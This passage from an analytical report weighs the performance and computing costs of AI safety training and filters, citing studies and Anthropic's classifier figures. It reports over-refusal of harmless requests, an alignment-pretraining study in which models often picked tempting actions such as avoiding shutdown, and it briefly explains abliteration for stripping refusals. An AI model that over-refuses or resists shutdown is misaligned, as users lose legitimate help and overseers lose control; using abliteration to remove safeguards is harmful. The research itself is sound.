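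The loss was probably larger because the model saw the same one-line thought 5,000 times and learned to think less about everything. Huang and colleagues did not report how many mathematics questions it refused, which would have helped to settle this. Short reasoning may not be the whole explanation, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites other research in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off.

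The averages are also sensitive to a few questions. SafeChain's ten-point loss on AIME24 comes from only three of 30 questions, but it makes up almost half of the 7.09-point average loss. Its 4.2-point loss on MATH500 comes from 21 questions and makes up a fifth of the average.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models built from the same Alibaba model, this time testing only GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one, a DeepSeek model, by 1.01 points, or two questions. Huang and colleagues suggest this loss was small because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled the way this model already reasoned. The other model, LIMO, lost 8.08 points with SafeChain, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. These losses conflict with the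 gains that SafeChain's creators had reported on some tests.

### What each language paid

Safety training may first make a model worse at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) collected such questions from three sets built to provoke over-refusal and translated them from English to test whether safety training makes models less useful to the same degree for users of every language.

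Companies rarely publish a model as it was before safety training, so Yoon and colleagues instead used models from which other developers had removed most refusals with a technique called abliteration. Abliteration finds the direction in a model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then alters the parameters so that the model can no longer produce activity along that direction. The altered model and the original answered the same questions, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. The safety cost is roughly the percentage of comparisons that the altered model won, with ties counting as half a win. A score of 50 means that the judge had no overall preference.

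The table averages the scores over the three sets of questions, with 100 questions from each set in each language.

| Language | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 55.6 |
| French | 60.4 | 38.6 | 32.0 | – |
| Vietnamese | 51.9 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 54.7 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 44.1 |
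| Korean | 53.9 | 40.6 | 37.6 | 43.8 |
| Thai | 48.9 | 40.9 | 38.6 | 45.0 |
| Ukrainian | 56.1 | 41.2 | 44.7 | – |

The Qwen3 column shows results with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Yoon and colleagues' full breakdown has different figures for Qwen3, including 41.3 for English, apparently because reasoning was on in those runs.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that people who use other languages consistently lose more to safety training than people who use English. Their results for Gemma and Qwen2.5 fit that conclusion. The pattern reverses for Qwen3, which they attribute to safety training having little effect outside English. Llama's results are mixed, and most of its gaps are small enough to be due to chance, since with 300 questions per language the standard error of the difference between two languages is about four points.

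The word "cost" is also misleading for Gemma and Qwen2.5. Every figure in their columns is below 50, so the judge usually preferred the safety-trained model in each of the eight languages. The tax was therefore negative by the formula at the start of this section, and English speakers gained the most.

But abliteration may have damaged the altered models, which would make safety training look better than it is. On a general test in English, the altered Gemma scored 73.2 and the original 75.6. The altered Gemma's English answers were also typically about 30 per cent shorter. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the average gap between English and five other languages fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma, and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5. On requests with no hint of danger, the gap fell to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5. The study is therefore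 better evidence that models lose more in some languages than in others, on requests near the boundary of what they will answer, than of how much they lose in any one language.

To check the substitute, Yoon and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from the same starting point. Both versions learned from 60,000 ordinary examples in several languages. One then got 20,000 more ordinary examples, and the other got 20,000 safety examples in English. In English, the version without safety data won 57.9 per cent of the comparisons, a modest loss for the safety-trained version. In Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, it won only 39.5 to 43.8 per cent. This is the study's cleanest baseline, but it covers only one small model.

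On the two easier sets of questions, the original models refused only slightly more often than the altered ones, so most of the gap came from questions that both answered, which a count of refusals would have missed. The judge mainly preferred answers with more usable steps and wider coverage. Its choices seem reasonable, since native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese agreed with them 88 to 93 per cent of the time when both the speaker and the judge picked a winner.

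### Training methods that reduce the loss

Lin and colleagues tried several remedies for forgetting, including stopping early and penalising large changes to the parameters. Most reduced the forgetting but also gave up some of the improvement from human feedback. The best remedy, also among the simplest, was to average the model's parameters from before and after the training. They improved on this by weighting the two versions differently in different layers. On Zephyr-7B, which had already had preference training, this method raised the reading score from 37.47 to 38.93 and the translation score from 36.55 to 37.23. Lin and colleagues say that it does not fully eliminate the forgetting. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) reports better results from averaging during training instead of afterwards. For reasoning models, researchers have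 also tried freezing the parameters that reasoning most depends on.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues instead change the direction of each training step. At every step, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which it uses to adjust each parameter in the way that most quickly improves the model on the current task. For example, safety training might call for moving one parameter by 3 and another by 4 in a two-parameter model whose general ability depends only on the first. The method discards the 3 and keeps the 4, an operation called projection, so the model still becomes safer, though more slowly, and its general ability stays roughly the same.

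A real model has billions of parameters, and nobody knows exactly which directions matter for its abilities. Sun, Zhang and colleagues estimate them from one or two hundred examples of each ability, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and repeat the estimate every few steps because the directions shift as the model changes. The protection is approximate and covers only the abilities that the examples represent.

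The table shows their results for supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The first six tests measure general ability, while WildChat and StrongReject measure safety. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B before | After safety training | With projection | Llama 3.1 8B before | After safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 | 67.28 | 43.25 | 57.67 |
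| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 | 1.90 | 0.28 | 3.28 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 34.18 | 30.98 | 31.31 | 22.90 | 26.94 | 27.95 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 | 71.07 | 69.00 | 70.00 |
| HHH (helpful, honest, harmless) | 88.77 | 88.36 | 88.98 | 86.61 | 84.53 | 84.98 |
| AdvGLUE (misleading wording) | 77.55 | 66.92 | 72.35 | 46.30 | 34.51 | 43.73 |
| Average of these six | 56.94 | 51.81 | 55.05 | 49.34 | 43.09 | 47.94 |
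| WildChat (safety) | 16.00 | 65.80 | 63.60 | 15.80 | 59.40 | 45.80 |
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 | 56.59 | 99.87 | 94.48 |

Projection reduced the average tax from 5.13 points to 1.90 for Qwen and from 6.26 to 1.41 for Llama. Qwen recovered almost all of its IFEval loss and kept nearly all its added safety, but its MMLU score was lower with projection than without it. Llama's WildChat score dropped by 13.6 points, so part of the reduction in its tax came from gaining less safety, as with OSHA's coke oven standard.

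Sun, Zhang and colleagues summarise the Qwen result as an average gain that rose from 33.98 to 42.74 per cent with projection. This figure averages the percentage change on ten tests, including the safety tests. SimpleQA, on which Qwen initially got roughly one question in thirty right, accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement. Qwen's score on it fell by 84 per cent without projection, from 3.33 to 0.53, but by only 9 per cent with projection. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also advise readers to look at the individual tests.

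Projection also lengthened supervised fine-tuning from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. In Leike's terms, the method replaces part of a performance tax with a development tax.

The SAVeR² method also uses projection, but discards part of a safety step only if that part would make the model worse at reasoning. In the two-parameter example, if moving the first parameter by 3 improved reasoning, SAVeR² would keep that change. Sun, Liu and colleagues say this effectively eliminates the tax for models of up to 671 billion parameters. However, they also train the model on reasoning problems during safety training. If the reasoning training raised the model's score by five points and the safety training lowered it by three, the model would end two points above where it started, and their formula would show no tax. It would be fairer to compare the model with one given only the reasoning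 training. Sun, Liu and colleagues do this in their mathematical analysis of a single step, but not in their definition of the tax for the whole training run.

### Whether the tax is falling

Researchers could see catalytic converters getting cheaper because they priced the same equipment repeatedly. Nobody has repeated the same measurements for safety training. Lin and colleagues measured translation and reading in a model with three billion parameters, Huang and colleagues measured mathematics and science in models about ten times larger, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues used different tests from either. The smaller performance loss in the latest study could be due to better methods or easier conditions.

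In a study that introduces a new method, that method almost always performs best, but the people who invented it usually chose the tests and ran the rival methods themselves. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried STAIR, an earlier method for improving safety without losing ability, and found that it cut Qwen's IFEval score from 64.33 to 26.99. STAIR's own developers might have got a better result.

Larger models don't reliably lose less performance from safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on IFEval. With DPO, the drop in score shrank as model size increased, from 6.47 points to 2.22 and then 1.11. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 5.36 to 3.32 points, then rose to 7.03.

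Even so, the tax on a given model probably falls as methods improve. DirectRefusal, the crudest method, lowered scores by about 31 points, and several later techniques recover much of what plain training loses. A developer that cited the 31 points as the safety tax would be basing its estimate on an outdated method. According to the 2025 survey, the remedies reduce the tax but leave a slight loss. New kinds of model can also bring the problem back, as reasoning models did after Lin and colleagues had found a partial remedy for ordinary ones.

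### From test scores to a developer's costs

All these experiments used models with published parameters, because outsiders can't retrain or alter a company's private models. They also used small academic safety datasets, with 1,000 examples in Huang and colleagues' experiments and 10,000 in those of Sun, Zhang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues say their result may not hold for safety training by reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used for R1. A leading developer has more data and skill than a university team, so its models might lose less performance. But it may also need safeguards that withstand determined attackers, which could reduce performance more.

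Developers could run a better experiment than any of these. Yoon and colleagues note that companies keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, trained to be useful without safety training, although these may not be entirely free of it. A developer could test such a version and its released model on the same questions to measure any performance lost to safety training, which outsiders have to guess at from abliterated copies.

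The academic tests of harm are a poor guide to what a regulator would require. One question Huang and colleagues use to illustrate safety training asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, and they treat an accurate answer as a safety failure. Training a model to refuse that question might reduce its performance more or less than training it to refuse help with biological weapons. Nobody can tell from these experiments, because none of them measured the effect on performance of training a model to refuse only one dangerous subject.

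Test scores also don't measure how often users ask the affected questions. Suppose safety training gives worse answers to a fifth of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and one request in a thousand is of that kind. The chatbot in the earlier example, which handles 20 billion requests a year, would then give a worse answer to one request in 5,000, or four million a year. For a company whose customers are mostly toxicologists, one request in ten might be of that kind, and the same training would worsen one answer in fifty, even though both companies could truthfully report the same test result.

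None of these studies followed users, so they don't show whether a 12-point loss on IFEval would drive customers away or go unnoticed.

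## Claims that safety costs nothing or pays for itself

Some developers and researchers report that safety measures leave a model's abilities unchanged or improve them, which would make the alignment tax negative. Researchers had reason to expect some loss of ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* traces the trade-off to image classifiers, which became less accurate when researchers trained them to resist deliberately altered images. For language models, the more optimistic claim comes mainly from three papers that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2021 and 2022.

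### The early results

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) tested a very mild measure on models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They began each request with a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models much worse, apparently by confusing them, but made the 13-billion and 52-billion models noticeably better. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse.

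Askell and colleagues concluded that the alignment tax on large models is small, but warned that it might be larger with stronger measures. No conversation in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, so the gains in programming don't measure any loss from refusals. The test scores also didn't account for the prompt's length, which took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) the models could read at once. The researchers avoided this by training the models to behave as if they had read the prompt, though people who compared the two versions slightly preferred the one with the real prompt.

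OpenAI's InstructGPT gave customers a much larger benefit. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 on example answers and then with RLHF. People hired to compare answers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3 got a prompt showing it how to follow instructions, so a prompt alone could have provided part of the gain.

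InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on public tests of reading, common sense and French translation, and Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the RLHF. The model then beat GPT-3 on the common-sense test but still trailed it on translation and two reading tests. The test scores probably overstate how much customers noticed these losses, because about 57 per cent of their requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming and only about 18 per cent were for classification or answering questions.

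The final RLHF run used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Leike's rough estimate for InstructGPT's whole development is higher, presumably because it also covers people and failed experiments.

InstructGPT shows the value of a model that follows instructions, not of one that refuses dangerous ones. Ouyang and colleagues told the people rating answers during training to put helpfulness first, and acknowledge that the model usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

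In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to be both helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer in some conversations and tried to provoke harmful answers in others, and the researchers used both sets of choices for RLHF. Small models' average scores on seven standard tests fell after this training, a loss the paper calls a "severe" alignment tax. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before without worked examples and about the same with them. Bai and colleagues answered "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training harms a large model's abilities.

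The gain disappeared when the model without RLHF was given worked examples, which suggests that RLHF mostly taught the model what kind of answer to give. The programming results also suggest this. RLHF improved the largest programming models, but adding a couple of code examples to the prompt improved the versions without RLHF slightly more.

Bai and colleagues also compared their models with raw models that had not been trained to help or to refuse. Suppose a raw model scores 50 on a measure of usefulness, a version trained only to be helpful scores 80, and a version trained to be helpful and harmless scores 77. The developer can truthfully report that its safe model gained 27 points over the raw one. But a rule requiring the model to refuse dangerous requests lowers the score by three points, because without the rule the developer would have sold the version that scores 80.

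The paper itself contains evidence that training for harmlessness can make a model less helpful. A preference model, which predicts the answers people will choose, did far worse than chance at judging harmlessness if it was trained only on choices about helpfulness, and vice versa. Some early chatbots from the project recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Training on more requests for help partly fixed this. The conflict between the two goals was smaller in larger models but didn't disappear. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight in training reduced the smallest preference model's accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 per cent, and the 52-billion-parameter model's by 1.5 per cent.

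Bai and colleagues warn that research on small models could mislead people about large ones, which is a reasonable objection to the experiments that found a loss in models of seven or eight billion parameters. But Huang and colleagues found losses in a 32-billion-parameter model, so size alone doesn't prevent them. The feedback in Bai's study also came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have favoured models of that size.

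### The argument for a negative tax

In 2024 some alignment researchers used these results to argue that the most valuable safety methods are the ones companies would adopt for profit, because companies will build more capable AI whatever safety researchers do. Companies have no reason to leave out a method that costs nothing, and competition forces them to adopt one that also improves the product. The researchers' main example was RLHF, which the leading developers all adopted, probably because it made their models better products.

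These researchers didn't claim that RLHF was a good enough safety method or that it would work on much more capable systems. They also accepted that a method can improve both safety and usefulness and still leave a trade-off between them. In the example above, RLHF raised the score from 50 to 80, but the developer then had to decide how many of those points to give up for harmlessness.

One critic replied that people use "alignment tax" for three different quantities. It can mean how much harder it is to build the nearest safe version of a transformative AI, one powerful enough to change society profoundly, than the nearest dangerous version. It can mean how much harder safety makes it to build the transformative AI that people are likely to build. Or it can mean how much alignment work reduces AI's general usefulness. RLHF is evidence only about the last of these. Suppose alignment work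 makes today's chatbots 10 per cent more useful, but a system that could safely run a country's power grid would take ten years to build and a dangerous one five. The tax on usefulness would be negative, even though safety adds five years. The proponents accepted this distinction, but argued that methods with a negative tax on usefulness would still be worth finding.

Other critics objected to crediting the whole gain to safety. If a company told its raters to reward only helpful answers, RLHF would probably make the model at least as capable as it does when they also reward harmless ones. The gain would then come from the method, and rewarding harmlessness would still make the model slightly less capable than it could have been. The company could also have spent the money on something else. If £1 million of alignment work improves a model by two points and £1 million of ordinary development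 improves it by five, a company that chooses alignment gives up three points.

The relationship between safety and usefulness may also change as a technology matures. Early cars were so dangerous that making them safer also made them more useful. Later measures, such as lower speed limits, made journeys slower. If AI develops in the same way, the gains of 2022 would be weak evidence that the next safeguard will also bring gains.

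### Claims from 2025 and 2026

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text about dual-use biology, which is useful for both medicine and weapons, from a model's training data. They report that this did not affect the model's general abilities. The model knew little about the subjects they used as a proxy for biological threats, and it still knew little after 10,000 steps of further training intended to restore the knowledge.

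Whether a safeguard like this is free depends on who uses the model. The developers of ESM3-open, a model that learns patterns in proteins much as a chatbot learns patterns in words, left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites results in which the model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly any worse for other proteins. A developer could call the safeguard almost free for most biologists, but a vaccine researcher would lose much of the model's value. The same paper cites experiments on language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering hurt the larger models' performance on the excluded subject more. Specialists may therefore lose more as models grow, even if the average user loses less.

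OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a way of training models to handle borderline requests. It penalises answers according to how dangerous they are and rewards any help the model can safely give, whereas refusal training teaches a model to decide whether a request is acceptable and then either answer or decline. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, trained the new way, was safer than its earlier model o3 on dual-use requests and substantially more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI also reports gains in controlled experiments.

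In those experiments, OpenAI compared the new method with refusal training. The gain therefore shows that the older safeguard was unnecessarily costly, but it does not show whether the new one costs anything compared with no safeguard. For a regulator whose baseline is what developers already do, refusal training may be the right comparison. A rule that made developers replace refusals with safe completions could plausibly save them money.

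Small changes to a safety method can affect how much usefulness a model loses. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes training a model to disagree with statements that express undesirable traits. Models trained instead to agree with desirable statements, or trained on both kinds, resisted attacks about as well but lost more usefulness. If a developer shows that one version causes little loss, the result may not hold for other versions.

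Research on AI agents, which use tools and take actions for a user, is less encouraging. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained agents in many ways and found that the safer versions were consistently less helpful. A straight line relating safety to helpfulness explained 77 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training for both at once only moved agents along that line, even though the training examples included behaviour that scored well on both, such as gathering information and then offering the user clear options without acting.

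### Alignment pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried to make models safer during their initial training. They suspected that models learn bad behaviour partly from the many stories and articles about AI systems that behave badly. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and for some they added invented documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text.

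They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action was always tempting, for example because it would let the AI avoid being shut down. The ordinary model chose it 45 per cent of the time and the model with the added documents 9 per cent. On questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the rates were 40 and 6 per cent. Removing discussion of AI from the training text lowered the rate only from 45 to 31 per cent on the first set of questions and from 40 to 22 per cent on the second. After further training in following instructions and safety, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the model with the documents.

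The table shows how the documents affected the models' abilities after that further training, measured as the percentage of correct answers. Tice and colleagues added the documents either throughout the initial training, only in its last tenth, or in a short extra stage at the end.

| Test | No added documents | Throughout | Last tenth only | Short extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
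| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 49.3 | 44.7 | 47.1 | 47.4 |

Tice and colleagues call this a "minimal safety tax" of at most four points. The average loss across the seven scores was about 4.6 points when the documents were present throughout, and about two points for the later versions. Scores on two tests fell by 11 points. Tice and colleagues describe the MMLU score as largely unchanged, but it fell by six points in both later versions.

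Sun, Zhang and colleagues presented an average loss of 5.13 points for Qwen as a serious problem that needed a new training method. In the other study, which used mostly different tests, a loss of roughly five points was presented as nearly negligible. A regulator therefore learns more from the scores than from how researchers describe them.

The result may also be partly due to chance. Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, an expensive AI chip, so Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the training and measure how much the scores vary between runs. Adding the documents late seems to be the better trade-off. In one comparison after the further training, the model with documents throughout chose badly 13.2 per cent of the time and the model with the short extra stage 15.2 per cent, but the second model lost less than half as much ability. These were small models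 choosing between two written options, and the researchers warn against concluding that the method alone makes a system safe.

### Which tests get published

Developers also choose which results to publish. If a safety method has no real effect on a model and the developer runs 20 slightly noisy tests, about ten scores will rise by chance. If the developer published only those, the method would appear to have a negative tax. Anthropic's early papers show no sign of this, since they reported tests on which the safer models did worse. But a company advertising a product has less reason to report such results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable. This would also expose safeguards that leave usefulness unchanged only because they have no effect.

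Most published comparisons also leave out delay. Safety training can raise a model's score but delay its release by, say, three months, and in a fast-moving market that delay may hurt the developer more than the higher score helps.

### The Porter hypothesis

People made similar claims about pollution rules long before RLHF. In the 1990s the economist Michael Porter argued that a well-designed environmental rule can push firms into innovations that recover some or all of the cost of complying, and sometimes more. Economists now separate a weak version of this *Porter hypothesis*, which says that rules make firms innovate, from a strong version, which says that the innovation covers the cost of complying.

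The vinyl chloride limit fits the weak version, because a better way of making PVC resin followed but the rule still cost producers money. Nortel's switch from CFCs fits the strong version, though it is only one company. Among workplace rules, the broadest support comes from two OSHA rules that the Office of Technology Assessment thought might have cost nothing or even saved money. But OSHA's rule on powered platforms saved far less than the agency had expected, so predictions can overstate savings as well as costs.

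RLHF resembles these cases because a method with a safety purpose turned out to improve the product. But it isn't evidence for Porter's hypothesis, which is about the effects of regulation, because no rule required developers to adopt RLHF.

### Why firms might not have adopted a free measure

If a safeguard really pays for itself, a company that wants profit should already be using it, and sometimes it is. Leading developers already use RLHF, for example, so a rule requiring it would now cost them almost nothing and achieve almost nothing. The rule might not even require developers to train for safety, since they could comply by training a model only to be helpful, much as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

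Porter answered that managers have limited time and information, so they overlook savings until a rule makes them look. This is plausible for AI, where the methods are new and change quickly. For example, OpenAI used refusal training in its products before it had a method it considered both safer and more helpful.

A safeguard can also be profitable for the industry as a whole but not for the company that buys it. If one chatbot helps someone carry out an attack, customers may lose trust in all chatbots, so each developer's precautions partly benefit its rivals. In that case every developer could gain from a rule that requires them all to adopt the safeguard, although none would adopt it alone.

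A company may have a more profitable use for its engineers than building a safeguard that pays for itself. Suppose the safeguard costs £100,000 of their time and brings in £120,000, while a new feature would cost the same and bring in £200,000. A developer that has to build the safeguard first gives up £80,000. Developers short of skilled staff could honestly describe the same safeguard as both profitable and a burden.

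The remaining possibility is that the measure doesn't pay for itself, and that the claim left out delay, over-refusal or losses to the customers it affects most. If a developer advertises a safeguard as free but doesn't use it in some of its own products, the regulator should ask why.

### What an advertised claim commits a developer to

These claims have legal consequences under a test like HSE's, which subtracts savings from the cost. If a safeguard's net cost is zero, that cost can't be grossly disproportionate to any risk it reduces, so the developer would have to adopt it even to reduce a small risk. A company that has told customers its biology screen costs nothing has weakened any later argument that the screen is too expensive.

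A developer that has called its safety screen free weakens its later plea that a rule would be too costly, but only if the rule requires the same screen at the same strength. Suppose the advertised screen catches 80 per cent of dangerous requests and blocks one harmless request in 10,000, and the regulator wants one that catches 99 per cent. The stricter screen might block one harmless request in 200. On 20 billion harmless requests a year, the number blocked would rise from two million to 100 million, so the developer could truthfully call the stricter screen costly after calling the first one free.

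A developer's claim that a safety measure costs nothing may not hold for its next model. Bai and colleagues found that the same training lowered the performance of small models and raised that of larger ones, and the effect could reverse again. The claim also doesn't apply to customers whom the original tests didn't represent. A developer that measured its screen on ordinary conversations can still argue that the screen would be a serious drawback in a product for virologists, but it should then have results from virologists to support that.

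## What safeguards in deployed models have cost

The cost of a filter is easier to measure than the cost of safety training. Anthropic has published figures for several versions of a filter called Constitutional Classifiers, so readers can follow its cost over time, much as Harrington and colleagues followed the cost of rules. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which built the filter, chose the tests and holds the traffic records.

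### One filter through several versions

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two classifiers, which are language models trained to judge whether text is harmful. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the chatbot's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. To train them, Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and had other models generate examples from it.

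The prototype screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers prioritised resistance to attack, and the prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. It also needed a lot of computing power, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the paper.

The researchers then added many more harmless subjects to the constitution, adjusted the score at which the classifiers block a message, and built the classifiers from a smaller model. On the prototype's subjects, the improved system refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic. A developer that had truthfully reported the prototype's figure to a regulator would have overstated the refusals 25-fold.

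The most commonly quoted figures are for a version that screened only for chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, so the rise amounts to 19 conversations. Anthropic points out that this is not statistically significant, which means only that the sample was too small to distinguish the rise from chance. If the true rise were 0.38 points, the chatbot in the earlier example, with 20 billion requests a year, would refuse 76 million more a year. The rise was also more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

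The 23.7 per cent is also an estimate. The researchers multiplied an assumed cost per token by the length of a sample of real queries, and assumed that the classifiers ran efficiently. They also partly chose the refusal rate, because they set limits on false alarms, such as at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on one public collection of conversations, and then picked the settings that caught the most attacks within those limits.

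*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor and compares it with a rebuilt version of the previous generation and two intermediate designs. The table shows the computing costs of the four systems, with the previous generation's set to 100.

| Version | Weapons screened for | Production traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | All four kinds | About 44% | High |
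| Improved method | All four kinds | About 1.74% | – |
| 2025 version | Chemical only | 0.38 points more than without the filter | 23.7% on top of the chatbot's own |
| Previous generation, rebuilt | All four kinds | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | All four kinds | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage design | All four kinds | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| 2026 successor | All four kinds | 0.050% | 3.5 |

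Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* claims an 87 per cent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. But the 0.38 figure comes from a different test, with a different constitution and chatbot. Compared with a rebuilt version of the previous generation, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 to 0.050 per cent. The new system also refused more traffic than either intermediate design.

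Anthropic measured the 0.05 per cent during a month-long shadow deployment that began in December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a system normally judges real traffic without changing what users see, so the figure can't show whether refusals would have annoyed users or driven customers away. Anthropic's announcement describes the refused queries as harmless, whereas Cunningham and colleagues count every query the system flagged. Some of those may have been dangerous, in which case the system flagged slightly fewer harmless queries than the figure implies.

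Computing cost fell by more. In the two-stage design, a small classifier reads everything and passes about 10 per cent of it to a larger one that costs three times as much. If the large classifier costs £1 per exchange, screening 100 exchanges costs about £33 for the small classifier and £10 for the large one. The successor replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple calculation on numbers the chatbot already produces while writing its answer, which costs almost nothing. The probe passes on only about 5.5 per cent of traffic, so screening 100 exchanges costs about £5.50 instead of £43. This eightfold saving matches the one Cunningham and colleagues report.

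The successor costs 3.5 per cent as much as the previous generation, which added 23.7 per cent to computing costs. That implies an added cost of about 0.8 per cent, close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.0. Opus is Anthropic's more expensive line of models. The same filter would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper chatbot, because the filter itself would cost about the same to run.

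A filter can also become cheaper by protecting less, just as the coke oven standard cost less because steelmakers didn't fully comply with it. Cunningham and colleagues found no sign of this. People whom Anthropic paid to attack the filter found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation and one in about 198,000 attempts on the successor. At the old rate, they would have found three or four on average in that many attempts, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. This is modest evidence that the successor is stronger, and nothing suggests that it is weaker.

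Anthropic's judgement of whether the 2025 figures were acceptable depended on the available alternative, and it changed once the company had a better one. Sharma and colleagues wrote that their classifiers "maintain deployment viability", citing the figures of 0.38 and 23.7 per cent. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the same two figures "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Mrinank Sharma, the first author of the earlier paper, wrote most of the later one.

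In February 2025 Anthropic said it was working to reduce both refusals and computing costs. It later reduced both, but because it had set no target, the outcome confirms only the direction of the change. A regulator that had used the 23.7 per cent figure to predict the cost of a rule taking effect in 2026 would have overstated the unit cost by a factor of more than twenty. The probe reduced the filter's cost, as the new way of stripping PVC resin had reduced the cost of controlling vinyl chloride.

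Developers may also add new safeguards while the old ones become cheaper. OpenAI monitors its GPT-6 Astra model for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper proposing a chip for running language models, the company says this monitoring has a significant computing cost. The claim is not supported by a figure or a later measurement, and a chip designer has some reason to repeat it.

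### One model with two sets of safeguards

Measuring Leike's performance tax requires an aligned and an unaligned version of the same model, which outsiders rarely have. Since June 2026 Anthropic has sold something close to such a pair. Claude Fable 5 is available to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, is available to a small group of vetted organisations. OpenAI also offers GPT-6 Astra in a public version and a restricted one for cybersecurity.

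Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at *distillation* (training a rival model on Claude's answers). An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers any request they flag. Anthropic says distillation could spread powerful AI without safeguards, but blocking it also protects Anthropic's business, so a regulator should not count all of the resulting loss as a cost of safety.

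These filters are much broader than the ones for weapons. Anthropic said they trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions, that it had tuned them cautiously to release the model quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05 per cent of queries. If sessions averaged 20 requests and the filters caught one in each affected session, they would catch up to 0.25 per cent of requests, five times the earlier rate. The cost of checking each request had fallen, but Anthropic was now screening for far more subjects because the model could do more harm.

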